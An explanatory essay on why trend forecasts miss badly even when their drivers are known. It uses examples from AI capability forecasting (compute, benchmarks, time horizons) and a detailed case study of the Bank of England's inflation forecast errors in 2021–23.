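# Why Forecasts of AI Trends Go Badly Wrong Even When the Causes Are Known

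## What does it mean to know what drives a trend?

Forecasting a trend means estimating the future values of a quantity that changes over time, such as the price of a basket of groceries, the number of people in hospital with influenza, or the best AI system's score on a mathematics test. A forecaster can extrapolate, which means continuing the past trend without modelling its causes, or work from drivers, which are the causes that push the trend up or down. For example, energy prices are a driver of inflation, and spending on chips is a driver of AI progress. Working from drivers seems safer, since someone who understands why something grows should have a better idea of how far it will go.

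Knowing what drives a trend is often not enough to predict it. A forecaster can list the right drivers, be right about the direction in which each one pushes, and still miss by a factor of ten. For example, more spending on chips does make AI systems better, but that fact is consistent with almost any amount of improvement next year. To predict the amount, the forecaster needs the size of each effect, a rule for combining them, and some reason to think that neither the sizes nor the rule will change. Modest errors in several of these can multiply into a very large one.

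### Explaining and predicting

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal explanations, from predictive modelling, which uses them to predict new or future observations. Many fields treat success at one as a sign of success at the other, but Shmueli argues that a strong causal relationship does not imply predictive power.

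Explaining a trend differs from predicting it partly because theories deal with abstractions such as poverty, trust or health, while statistical models use measurements such as incomes, questionnaire answers or visits to a doctor. A theory can be right about poverty and still give poor forecasts of recorded income. Timing also matters, because an explanation can draw on facts that weren't available when the forecast had to be made. In Shmueli's example, the barrel helps explain how good a wine turned out, so an explanatory model should include it, but someone predicting the quality while the grapes are still on the vine doesn't have that information yet.

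The least intuitive part is statistical. When a forecaster fits a model to past data and applies it to a new case, the expected squared error splits into three terms:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

A model's expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and estimation variance. Noise is the scatter that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form, for instance by leaving out a real cause. Estimation variance comes from having only a limited sample with which to estimate the model's parameters. Someone who wants to explain a trend tries to reduce bias, because bias means a false picture of the causes, while someone who wants to predict it tries to reduce the total error. Suppose the noise is 10. A complete model has no bias, but it has many parameters to estimate from little data, so its variance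 is 9. A crude model that omits a weak cause has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1. The complete model's expected error is 19, and the crude model's is 15. With more data, the variance shrinks and the complete model predicts better, so the risk that a truer model predicts worse is greatest when the record is short.

Shmueli cites a search of 1,072 papers published in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006. Only 52 empirical papers made predictive claims, and only seven of those did proper predictive modelling or testing. One field two decades ago can't represent all of science, but it is a familiar habit to trust a model because it fits the past and then use it to predict the future.

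### Causes as tendencies

Philosophers of economics reached a similar conclusion much earlier by thinking about causes. *Inexactness in Economic Theory* (Hausman, 2023) reconstructs the view of John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher and economist, that economics is an "inexact" science because economists know the laws of the greater causes but not those of the lesser ones. Mill compared economics to the study of tides. The pull of the Sun and the Moon explains why the sea rises, but predicting how high it will rise in a particular harbour also requires knowing the shape of the shore and the sea bed, and the scientists of Mill's day had neither these facts nor the laws of the minor causes. Mill counted astronomy as exact because its laws cover all the causes at work and specify how much each contributes to the effect.

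A law about a major cause describes what Mill called a tendency, an influence that continues even when other causes offset it. A higher price for coffee tends to reduce coffee sales, even in a year when sales rise because incomes have risen faster. This makes claims about drivers hard to refute but easy to overrate. The rise in sales doesn't disprove the claim about price, but that claim alone would not have led anyone to expect the rise.

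A forecaster also needs to know how tendencies combine. In an example of Hausman's, each $1 increase in a good's price cuts its sales by 1,000 units, and each $1 increase in a rival good's price adds 200. If the good's price rises by $5 and the rival's by $10, sales fall by 3,000 units, a loss of 5,000 offset by a gain of 2,000. This calculation is right only if the two effects add. If price changes shift sales by percentages, the effects multiply. With initial sales of 10,000 units, a 50% fall and a 20% rise leave 7,000 units if the effects add and 6,000 if they multiply. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every cause and its strength but still differ by 1,000 units because they combined the effects differently.

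Some causes don't follow such a rule. The effect of pouring water over salt depends on which other chemicals are in the bowl. Mill simply asserted that economic causes combine as forces do in mechanics, each making its own contribution whatever the others do. Hausman sees no way to justify that assumption except by checking the combined predictions against what happens. That seems right, but forecasters of new situations can't make that check.

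### Five places where a forecast can fail

A forecast can therefore go wrong in five places even when its list of causes is right. A household forecasting its gas bill for the coming winter can run into all five. It knows that cold weather, a high thermostat and a high gas price raise the bill.

The *driver path* is the set of values that a driver takes over the forecast period. The household budgets for an ordinary winter and gets three weeks of hard frost in February. It knew how frost affects gas bills but had no reliable weather forecast, and knowing more about boilers would not have provided one.

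*Effect size* is how much the outcome changes for a given change in a driver. Suppose the winter is five degrees colder than the last, as expected, but each degree adds 10% to the bill instead of the 4% the household assumed. The bill rises by 50%, and the household has saved only enough for a 20% rise.

An *interaction* exists when the effect of one driver depends on the level of another. Turning the thermostat up by two degrees costs little in a well-insulated flat but much more in a draughty house. A family that moves from the flat to the house and relies on its old figure will underestimate the cost, even though the figure was accurate for the flat and the family knows that draughts raise heating bills.

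A *structural break* is a lasting change in the level, growth rate or relations that a model treats as fixed. For example, one of the adults starts to work from home in January, and the heating, which used to go off at eight in the morning, now runs all day. The past ten years of bills are from a house that was empty on weekdays. The old pattern returns after a frost, but this change lasts. Whether an event counts as a structural break or an error in the driver path depends on which drivers the model includes. If the household had included hours spent at home, the same event would have been a wrong value for that driver. In practice, a break is often a change in a driver that the forecaster left out because it had never changed before.

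That leaves the *measurement of the outcome*. The household wants to know what it will cost to keep warm, and uses its gas bill as the measure. Then somebody buys an electric heater, and the gas bill comes in below the forecast while the cost of keeping warm goes up. Anyone who looks only at the gas bill will draw the wrong lesson about the forecast.

Errors in two of these places can cancel out. If the winter had been only two degrees colder, with each degree adding 10%, the bill would have risen by the 20% that the household forecast, and the forecast would have looked excellent. Rerunning the calculation afterwards with the values that the drivers actually took can show this. If the forecast error disappears, it came from the predicted path of the drivers. If the error remains, or a forecast that had looked right becomes wrong, the problem is in the effect sizes, the interactions, a break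 or the measurement.

### Conditional forecasts and superforecasters

Rerunning a forecast in this way turns it into a conditional forecast, which states what will happen if stated assumptions hold. An unconditional forecast states what the forecaster expects to happen, given all the information available at the time. *Forecasts and Inflation Reports* (Faust and Leeper, 2005) illustrates the difference with a long bus journey. A passenger asks the driver how long the trip will take. "Usually 48 hours" would be an unconditional forecast. Instead, the driver says that the trip takes 48 hours on average at 60 miles an hour, with a negligible risk of collision, and 40 hours at 80 miles an hour, allowing for a one percent chance of a crash. Both statements may be correct, but the passenger still doesn't know when the bus will arrive, because the driver hasn't said how fast it will go.

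Faust and Leeper wrote about central banks, which commonly publish inflation forecasts that assume a path for interest rates. If the bank expects the assumed path and its model is linear, so that equal changes in the interest rate always have equal effects, the conditional and unconditional forecasts have the same central value. Even then, the conditional forecast leaves out uncertainty about the path. In other cases the two can differ a good deal, and it is unfair to score them the same way. A conditional forecast is not wrong merely because its assumption failed, and one that comes true despite a false assumption may indicate a flawed method. Faust and Leeper point out that economists who test central banks' forecasts nonetheless usually treat them as unconditional. Making a forecast conditional protects the forecaster only from errors in the driver path, not from anything else on the list.

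Forecasting tournaments mostly ask for unconditional forecasts, often as probabilities, and score them against what happens. A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accuracy in these tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the evidence in detail. Superforecasters are mostly generalists, and their record of accurate prediction doesn't show that they can explain the trends they predict.

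### The vocabulary of AI progress

AI forecasts rely on a few specialised quantities. *Training compute* is the number of calculations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Algorithmic progress* means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better training data as algorithmic progress, and its writer suspects that data account for much of the gain. The essay gives the writer's views, not those of Epoch AI as a whole. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, so a developer that triples its training compute while its methods become three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute.

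Compute is much easier to measure than algorithmic progress, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) notes. The estimates of algorithmic progress gathered in the Epoch AI essay have error bars that run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The writer's own best guess is around tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. All these figures show progress, but the range of possible rates is wide enough to make almost any forecast that depends on the rate unreliable.

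The multiplication also leaves out the fact that the gain from better methods can depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. According to the Epoch AI essay, the Transformer's advantage in efficiency was 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so it grew about fourfold as compute grew thirtyfold. These were small training runs, and it is unclear whether the advantage keeps growing at the scale of leading models.

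Measuring the outcome is harder still. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, and it reaches *saturation* when the top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates one model from another. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A later model cannot do noticeably better on any of these, however much more capable it is. A high score also does not establish what a model can do at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

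A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It is an attempt to measure AI ability on a scale with no upper limit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI, it fits a curve of the chance of success against the human time and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and is often misread to mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

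The time-horizon scale also has problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a steady trend in the horizon need not mean steady progress in ability. METR also has too few long tasks, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its May 2026 task set. Choices in the analysis now affect the results more, too. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

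AI forecasters thus have to predict capabilities that change quickly and are getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026) knew the past trend in time horizons, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* still judged forecasts only seven weeks old to be much too conservative, based on an estimate with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

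## How does a modest error about a driver become a gross error in the forecast?

### Compounding

If a forecaster expects each of three drivers to grow 1.5-fold a year and each grows 2-fold, every estimate is 25% too low, which is a modest error. But if the outcome is the product of the three drivers, it grows 8-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.4-fold (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). After one year the outcome is 2.4 times the forecast. After ten years it is about 5,600 times the forecast, because the error compounds each year.

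The same mistake looks smaller when the forecast is a date. A million-fold gain takes 11.4 years at the expected rate but 6.6 years at the true rate, so the forecast date is almost five years too late.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and show where the 5,600 comes from:

log of (outcome ÷ forecast) = years ahead × sum of the errors in the drivers' log growth rates

Each driver contributes an error of ln 2 − ln 1.5, or about 0.29 a year, to the logarithm of the forecast. The three errors add up to 0.86 a year and 8.63 over ten years, so the forecast is off by a factor of e<sup>8.63</sup>, or about 5,600. An error in a growth rate is added every year, whereas an error in a starting level is added only once.

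Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, checked how such errors grow in practice. They took cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and milk, pretended to stand at various dates in the past, and forecast that each cost would keep changing at its recent average rate. Part of the resulting error comes from random shocks, which accumulate over time. The rest comes from having estimated the growth rate from a short record. If the record covers *m* years and the forecast looks *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error (of the log cost) is proportional to

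τ + τ²/m

The shocks account for the τ term, and the misjudged growth rate for the τ²/m term. With five years of data, a forecast one year ahead has 1 unit of error from shocks and 0.2 from the growth rate. Ten years ahead, these rise to 10 and 20, and twenty years ahead to 20 and 80. The formula fitted the actual errors well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for similarity between shocks in neighbouring years. A simple extrapolation can therefore come with realistic error bars, but they widen quickly, and most of the widening at long range comes from misjudging the growth rate.

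People are also bad at compounding in their heads. In an experiment reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants in March 2020 guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the subjects who estimated case numbers expected others to guess too low, but the subjects guessed too low themselves. They did better when the experimenters described the growth by its doubling time.

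### Errors that lean the same way

Now let the forecaster set two drivers too low and the third too high, at 1.5, 1.5 and 2.67. Each is off by the same factor as before, but the product is 6, and the million-fold gain arrives after 7.7 years on this forecast against a true 6.6. The date is nearly right. (The forecast quantity after ten years is still 18 times too small, which is poor but a long way from 5,600.)

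If three such errors are independent and each is as likely to be high as low, they will be a mix of high and low three-quarters of the time. The forecast is then 5.8 or 7.7 years, within about a year of the truth. If the errors always share a direction, the forecast is always either 4.7 years too late or 1.9 years too early. Forecasters often break a hard question into parts in the hope that the errors will cancel, which works to the extent that the errors are independent. Independent errors of equal size add up roughly with the square root of their number, so three of them produce a total error about 1.7 times as large as one alone, while three that share a direction produce a total error three times as large.

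Errors about different drivers are likely to share a direction. The same person usually estimates all the drivers, from the same information and in the same mood, and someone who rounds one number down to be safe will probably round the others down too. Farmer and Lafond list common information, herding and vested interest among the biases of expert opinion. They cite forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States, which were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. In the Biological Anchors report, a 2020 forecast of when AI would match human abilities, the errors about growth in effective compute "all shared the same direction", according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

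Sometimes the drivers share a cause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of experiments, which need compute. In the model, the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the log growth rate of experimental compute. Suppose that compute for training and experiments grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. If growth in compute then falls to 2-fold, which is half the old rate in logarithms, the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency also halves. Algorithmic efficiency then grows 1.7-fold a year, and effective compute grows 3.5-fold. A forecaster who foresaw the slowdown in compute but treated algorithmic progress as a separate trend would have expected effective compute to grow 6-fold. The model may overstate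 the link because it leaves out researchers' labour, but any such link makes errors about the two drivers tend to go in the same direction.

Errors can also go unnoticed when they offset each other, as in the gas bill example. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* breaks down the errors in the US government's forecasts from 1982 to 2003 by sector: homes, shops and offices, industry, and transport. The forecasts of total energy consumption were quite accurate, but much larger errors in the sector forecasts were cancelling out. No one could tell from the totals what would happen in a year when the sector errors stopped cancelling.

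### Drivers that depend on each other

The arithmetic so far multiplies the drivers together, and that is already an assumption about how they interact. It can be badly wrong when one driver grows much faster than another. Economists often describe the possibilities with a single formula for output *Y* from two inputs, *K* and *L*:

Y = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

*K* could be the computing power of a research laboratory and *L* the work of its researchers. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, like two brands of the same fuel, and having plenty of one fully makes up for a lack of the other. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, each becomes indispensable, like left and right shoes. When ρ is near 0, the drivers multiply, because the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. Each 1% increase in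 *K* then adds about half a percent to output, however much *K* there already is.

Start with both inputs at 1, hold *L* there, and raise *K*:

| ρ | Relation between the inputs | Output when K rises tenfold | Output when K rises a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 500 |
| 0.5 | good substitutes | 4.3 | 266 |
| near 0 | inputs multiply | 3.2 | 32 |
| −1 | poor substitutes | 1.8 | 2.0 |
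| towards −∞ | each indispensable | 1 | 1 |

Two forecasters can therefore agree that *K* matters and will rise a thousandfold, and still expect anything from no gain in output to a 500-fold gain. At ρ = −1, output can at most double while *L* stays at 1, however large *K* becomes.

Past data often can't show which row is right. If *K* and *L* have always grown at the same rate, output has grown at that rate too, whatever ρ is. Even if one has grown slightly more than the other, ρ makes little difference. A 10% rise in *K* alone raises output by 5.0% if ρ is 1 and by 4.8% if ρ is −1, and real data are too noisy to tell these apart. The value of ρ starts to matter only when one input grows far more than the other, and forecasters then have no past data to go by. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that the inputs are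 close substitutes under one model setup and near-perfect complements under another, using the same data.

The degree of substitution can also change over time. *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016) criticises climate-economy models that use this formula for the switch between energy technologies. The formula fixes how easily one input replaces another, but replacing an old technology tends to get easier as the new one spreads. A model with a fixed value would then make the later stages of the switch look harder than they are. (Readers who compare sources should check the sign, because that paper, like some others, writes ρ with the opposite sign, and a number copied from one convention to the other turns substitutes into complements. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ) in the convention used here, avoids the confusion.)

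### S-shaped scores

Some errors arise only when the forecaster converts progress into a score. A benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it must flatten near both limits even when progress is steady. Forecasters usually undo this flattening by converting the score *p* into log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Log-odds are 0 at a score of 50%, negative below it, and positive above it.

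Suppose a series of AI systems improves by one unit of log-odds a year, starting at −5. The yearly scores are 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. Someone who saw only the first three scores would think that almost nothing was happening. If they extended the latest gain of about 3 points a year, they would predict roughly 14% three years later, when the actual score would be 50%. Someone who extended the 23-point gain that brought the score to 73% would predict 96% for the next year, when the actual score would be 88%. The first person would probably describe a sudden leap and the second a plateau, although the log-odds rose at a constant rate.

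Log-odds also change which gains look important. Going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, nearly as large as the 0.81 step from 10% to 20%. Going from 10% to 12% also adds two points, but it is a step of only 0.20. A forecaster who dismisses a move from 2% to 4% as noise may be ignoring most of a year's progress.

This reading is built into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on one scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* is

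expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

The log-odds of the score are then α(*C* − *D*), which is linear in capability, and the slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty on this scale, have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150 points, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. So a forecaster who borrows the slope from a different benchmark can be right about the pace of AI progress and still be wrong about when models will score highly on the one being forecast.

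The S-shape also distorts how forecasts are judged afterwards. If a forecaster underestimates capability by one unit of log-odds and predicts a score of 50%, the actual score will be 73% and the forecast will look badly wrong. The same error in a forecast of 98.2% will look very accurate, because the actual score will be 99.3%.

Log-odds can be trusted only so far. The straight line is a modelling choice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, had generally assumed that accuracy rises roughly linearly with capability, which would make a rise from 2% to 4% equal to one from 10% to 12%. Low scores are also noisy. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, going from 2% to 4% means solving one more task, and the statistical error in the log-odds of a 2% score is about 1, which is larger than that step. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores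 lie between 10% and 90%.

Pass-or-fail marking can bend the curve even more sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises smoothly with the scale of the model, but the benchmark records only whether it exceeds a threshold, so the recorded ability jumps when the score crosses that threshold. Tasks with many steps can produce a similar effect. If a problem has ten steps and one slip spoils the answer, an AI that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports this pattern among 19 models, which scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and then improved abruptly. The paper attributes this to errors accumulating across the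 steps.

That explanation doesn't cover every jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell into separate clusters of weak and strong performance. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, which also revealed clusters that accuracy had hidden. A forecaster who sees a sudden rise should therefore check the scoring method first, but cannot assume that the underlying progress was smooth.

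### Why dates are more forgiving than quantities

When a quantity grows at a steady rate, the waiting time for a target is

years to target = log of (target ÷ starting level) ÷ log growth rate per year

An error in the target usually moves the forecast date less than an error in the growth rate, because the wait depends only on the logarithm of the target. A million-fold gain at 8-fold a year takes 6.6 years, and a target ten times further away adds 1.1 years. Misjudging each of the three drivers as 1.5-fold a year instead of 2-fold moved the date by 4.7 years. The target would have to be wrong by a factor of about 18,000 to move the date that far.

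METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses this reasoning to defend its forecasts. Time horizons had been doubling one to four times a year, so measurements that were off by a factor of ten would shift a given capability's arrival by only around two years. The reasoning also applies to uncertainty about the present level. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, that elevenfold range corresponds to only two years of progress.

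If growth speeds up by a fixed rule, the forecast can stop depending on the target. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by a group called the AI Futures Project, came with a forecast of when AI would surpass human programmers. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.5 months. The doubling times (4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on) never add up to more than 45 months, however many doublings there are. Titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* points out that the curve reaches infinity at the same moment whether the AI starts with a horizon of 15 minutes or of a nanosecond. All the uncertainty is in the growth parameters, but the original model treated the 10% as certain. Had it been 5%, the limit would have been 90 months. The group defended the exercise but accepted some of the criticism. Its *Response to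 titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that correcting the errors and weaknesses found by titotal and another critic moved one median date from August 2027 to November 2029.

An error about the target matters more when the target is close, since a tenfold error about a target only ten times away is as large as the whole forecast. It also shifts the date more if growth has slowed by the time the target is reached. Suppose the 8-fold annual growth lasts for five years and then drops to 1.5-fold. The million-fold gain now takes 13.4 years instead of 6.6, and a target ten times higher adds another 5.7 years instead of 1.1.

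Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. They used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–30 rate afterwards. Under these assumptions, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it still has further to grow when compute growth slows.

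## Why did central banks misjudge inflation in 2021–23?

Each quarter the Bank of England publishes an inflation forecast and the paths it assumed for several drivers of inflation, including the price of gas and its own interest rate. Economists can therefore rerun a failed forecast with the actual paths. In the summer of 2021 the Bank named most of the forces that would soon push prices up, but its inflation forecast for the end of 2022 was about eight percentage points too low.

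### From 4% to 11%

The Bank of England aims for 2% annual inflation, measured by the consumer prices index (CPI), which tracks the cost of a typical basket of goods and services. In June 2021 inflation was 2.5%. *Bank Rate maintained at 0.1%* (2021), which contains the minutes of the Bank's August meeting, mentions higher energy prices, disrupted supply chains, shortages of inputs and firms' difficulty hiring workers. The Bank expected inflation to reach 4% in the last quarter of 2021 and then fall back close to 2%, because it thought these cost pressures would "prove transitory". Adjusted for pandemic distortions, pay seemed to be growing about as fast as it had before the pandemic.

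Three months later the Bank expected inflation to peak at 5% in April 2022 (City A.M., *Inflation to peak at five per cent, warns Bank of England*). On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, it expected a peak of about 7¼% (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting*, 2022). In May it expected inflation of slightly over 10% in the last quarter of the year (Bank of England, 2022). Inflation peaked at 11.1% in October.

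The causes that central banks cited hardly changed as the inflation figures rose. In February 2022 the Bank of England (2022) still attributed inflation mainly to the prices of globally traded goods, then to energy, and to a lesser extent to a tight labour market. It still expected inflation to be only a little above 2% two years later.

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, later reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at its request. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), criticises the Bank's "incrementalism". Staff began each forecast from the previous one and made marginal adjustments, which works in most quarters but can delay recognition of a basic change.

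### Dividing the error

The rerun, which keeps the old models, divides a miss into two parts:

outcome − forecast = (rerun − forecast) + (outcome − rerun)

The first bracket is the error in the driver paths, and the second is everything else, including the judgements officials add to the models' results. Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England routinely separate its forecast errors this way, and its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) contains the results.

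Inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the August 2021 forecast. The largest error was in the price of gas. The Bank takes its energy prices from financial markets, and the gas price path it used in August 2021 was 77% below the price gas reached a year later. With the actual energy prices, the forecast would have been about 4 points higher.

| Part of the miss | Percentage points | Kind of error |
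|---|---|---|
| Energy prices rose more than assumed | about 4 | driver path |
| Other countries' export prices rose more than expected | almost 1 | driver path |
| Those export prices had a larger and faster effect on UK prices than usual | about 2 | effect size |
| Remainder | about 1 | mixed |

On these figures, driver paths account for about 60% of the miss, but that share is uncertain. The Bank's staff calculated energy's 4 points with a 2025 version of their main model, which treats energy better than the version they used in 2021, so some of those points may belong to effect sizes. The 2 points for export prices are a staff estimate based on how the prices of particular goods moved, which is weaker evidence than rerunning the model.

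The parts of the error also share causes. Higher energy prices raised the cost of making goods abroad, so the errors about energy and export prices went in the same direction. The remainder may include changes in how firms behaved, since they could pass on higher costs more easily when every competitor faced them too. The Bank's core models are linear and can't capture such changes.

Interest rates affect inflation, but they also respond to it. In August 2021 markets expected the Bank of England to raise its interest rate by 0.45 percentage points over three years. Because inflation was so high, the Bank raised the rate by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023. These increases held inflation down, so without them the inflation forecast would have been even less accurate.

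### Prices, wages and prices again

The two-year-ahead forecasts failed for a different reason. In forecasts from August 2021 onwards, the Bank underestimated inflation two years ahead by an average of nearly 2 percentage points, and wage growth by nearly 3. The rerun barely helps explain these errors. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed in its forecasts between November 2021 and August 2022, which should have made inflation lower than forecast, so the paths of the drivers can't explain why it was higher.

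The Bank of England attributes much of the error to what economists call second-round effects. When prices rise, workers ask for higher pay to compensate, and employers who grant it raise their own prices to cover the cost. *Wage pass-through* is the share of inflation that reaches pay. If prices rise by 10%, inflation adds 8% to wages when pass-through is 80%, and 6% when it is 60%.

A small error in this share can cause a large error in an inflation forecast. Hendry and Muellbauer's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?*, published by the Economics Observatory, describes a model of UK inflation that Hendry and colleagues, not the Bank, estimated on a century and a half of data. The model's forecasts assumed a pass-through of 80% for both 2022 and 2023, but the true figure was 90% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The model forecast the 2022 surge well but predicted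 too much inflation for 2023. The error in pass-through added about two points to the 2023 forecast, which is roughly 20% of an inflation rate of 9% or 10%.

One group of economists and the Bank both correctly expected prices to affect wages, but neither knew how strongly. The economists, who included this effect in their model, forecast too much inflation for 2023, while the Bank forecast too little over the same period.

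The Bank of England's forecasts probably understated the effect of wages on prices. Kanngiesser and Willems (2024), in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, looked for errors that the Bank could have predicted from its own figures. If the Bank had estimated the effect of wages correctly, its wage forecasts would not have predicted its inflation errors. But when it forecast strong growth in real wages (wages after allowing for inflation), inflation two and three years later tended to be higher than forecast. This pattern appears in forecasts made since late 2011 but isn't clear in the whole record since 1997. The effect may have grown, or the shorter record may be misleading, as such tests are sensitive to the choice of period.

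Economists have estimated the second-round effects in the UK by adapting a model that Bernanke and the economist Olivier Blanchard built to explain US inflation. They start the model in late 2019, feed it only outside shocks, such as energy prices, food prices and shortages, and use it to calculate wages, prices and expectations. Running it with and without the link from prices to wages shows how much that link contributed. According to the Bank of England, it added nearly one percentage point to UK inflation in late 2023. Energy and food, supply bottlenecks, the tight labour market and weak productivity also play large roles in the model. This supports the Bank's list of causes, but also shows that the list wasn't enough without the right strength of feedback from prices to wages.

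Expectations are part of that loop. Hendry and Muellbauer think the Bank relied too much on "anchored expectations", meaning that households and firms would go on expecting low inflation because they were used to it. The Bank now thinks wage-setting may have changed more permanently, with workers more resistant to cuts in real pay. That would be a structural break, but a slow recovery from a very large shock would look much the same for several years, and the data can't yet distinguish the two.

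### The same shock in 1974

Hendry and Muellbauer compare Britain's inflation surge in 2022 with the one in 1974, which also came with a war and an energy crisis. In 1974 commodity prices rose by 130% and UK inflation was 16%. In 2022 energy prices rose by 170% and inflation was 9%, even though interest rates were far lower. A forecaster who applied the 1974 ratio to 2022 would have predicted inflation of about 21%.

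The main difference that they point to is that the British economy depended much more on energy in the 1970s. It has since almost stopped using coal, and it uses far less oil and gas. Hendry and Muellbauer put the role of energy in 1973 at 50% above its recent level. Allowing for that reduces the prediction from 21% to about 14%, which is still well above 9%. (The calculation is crude. It treats energy as the only cause of inflation in both years, and it compares commodities in general with oil and gas.)

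Wages probably explain part of the rest. In 1973 inflation was already high, and pass-through from prices to wages was close to 100%. By 2021 inflation had been low for years, and people lose little by ignoring low inflation, so pay doesn't follow prices closely. Pass-through therefore depends on the level of inflation, an interaction that a linear model leaves out. An estimate from the calm decade before 2021 would have been too low for 2022, and one from the 1974 crisis would have been too high.

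### Errors in the other direction

By the summer of 2022 the Bank had taken account of the rise in gas prices, but it then wrongly assumed that they would stay high. Its convention was to follow market prices for six months and then hold energy prices constant, even though markets expected them to keep falling after that. They fell even faster than markets expected. Bernanke shows that one of the Bank's year-ahead inflation forecasts for 2023 was more than 2 percentage points too high, and the gas assumption is the most likely reason.

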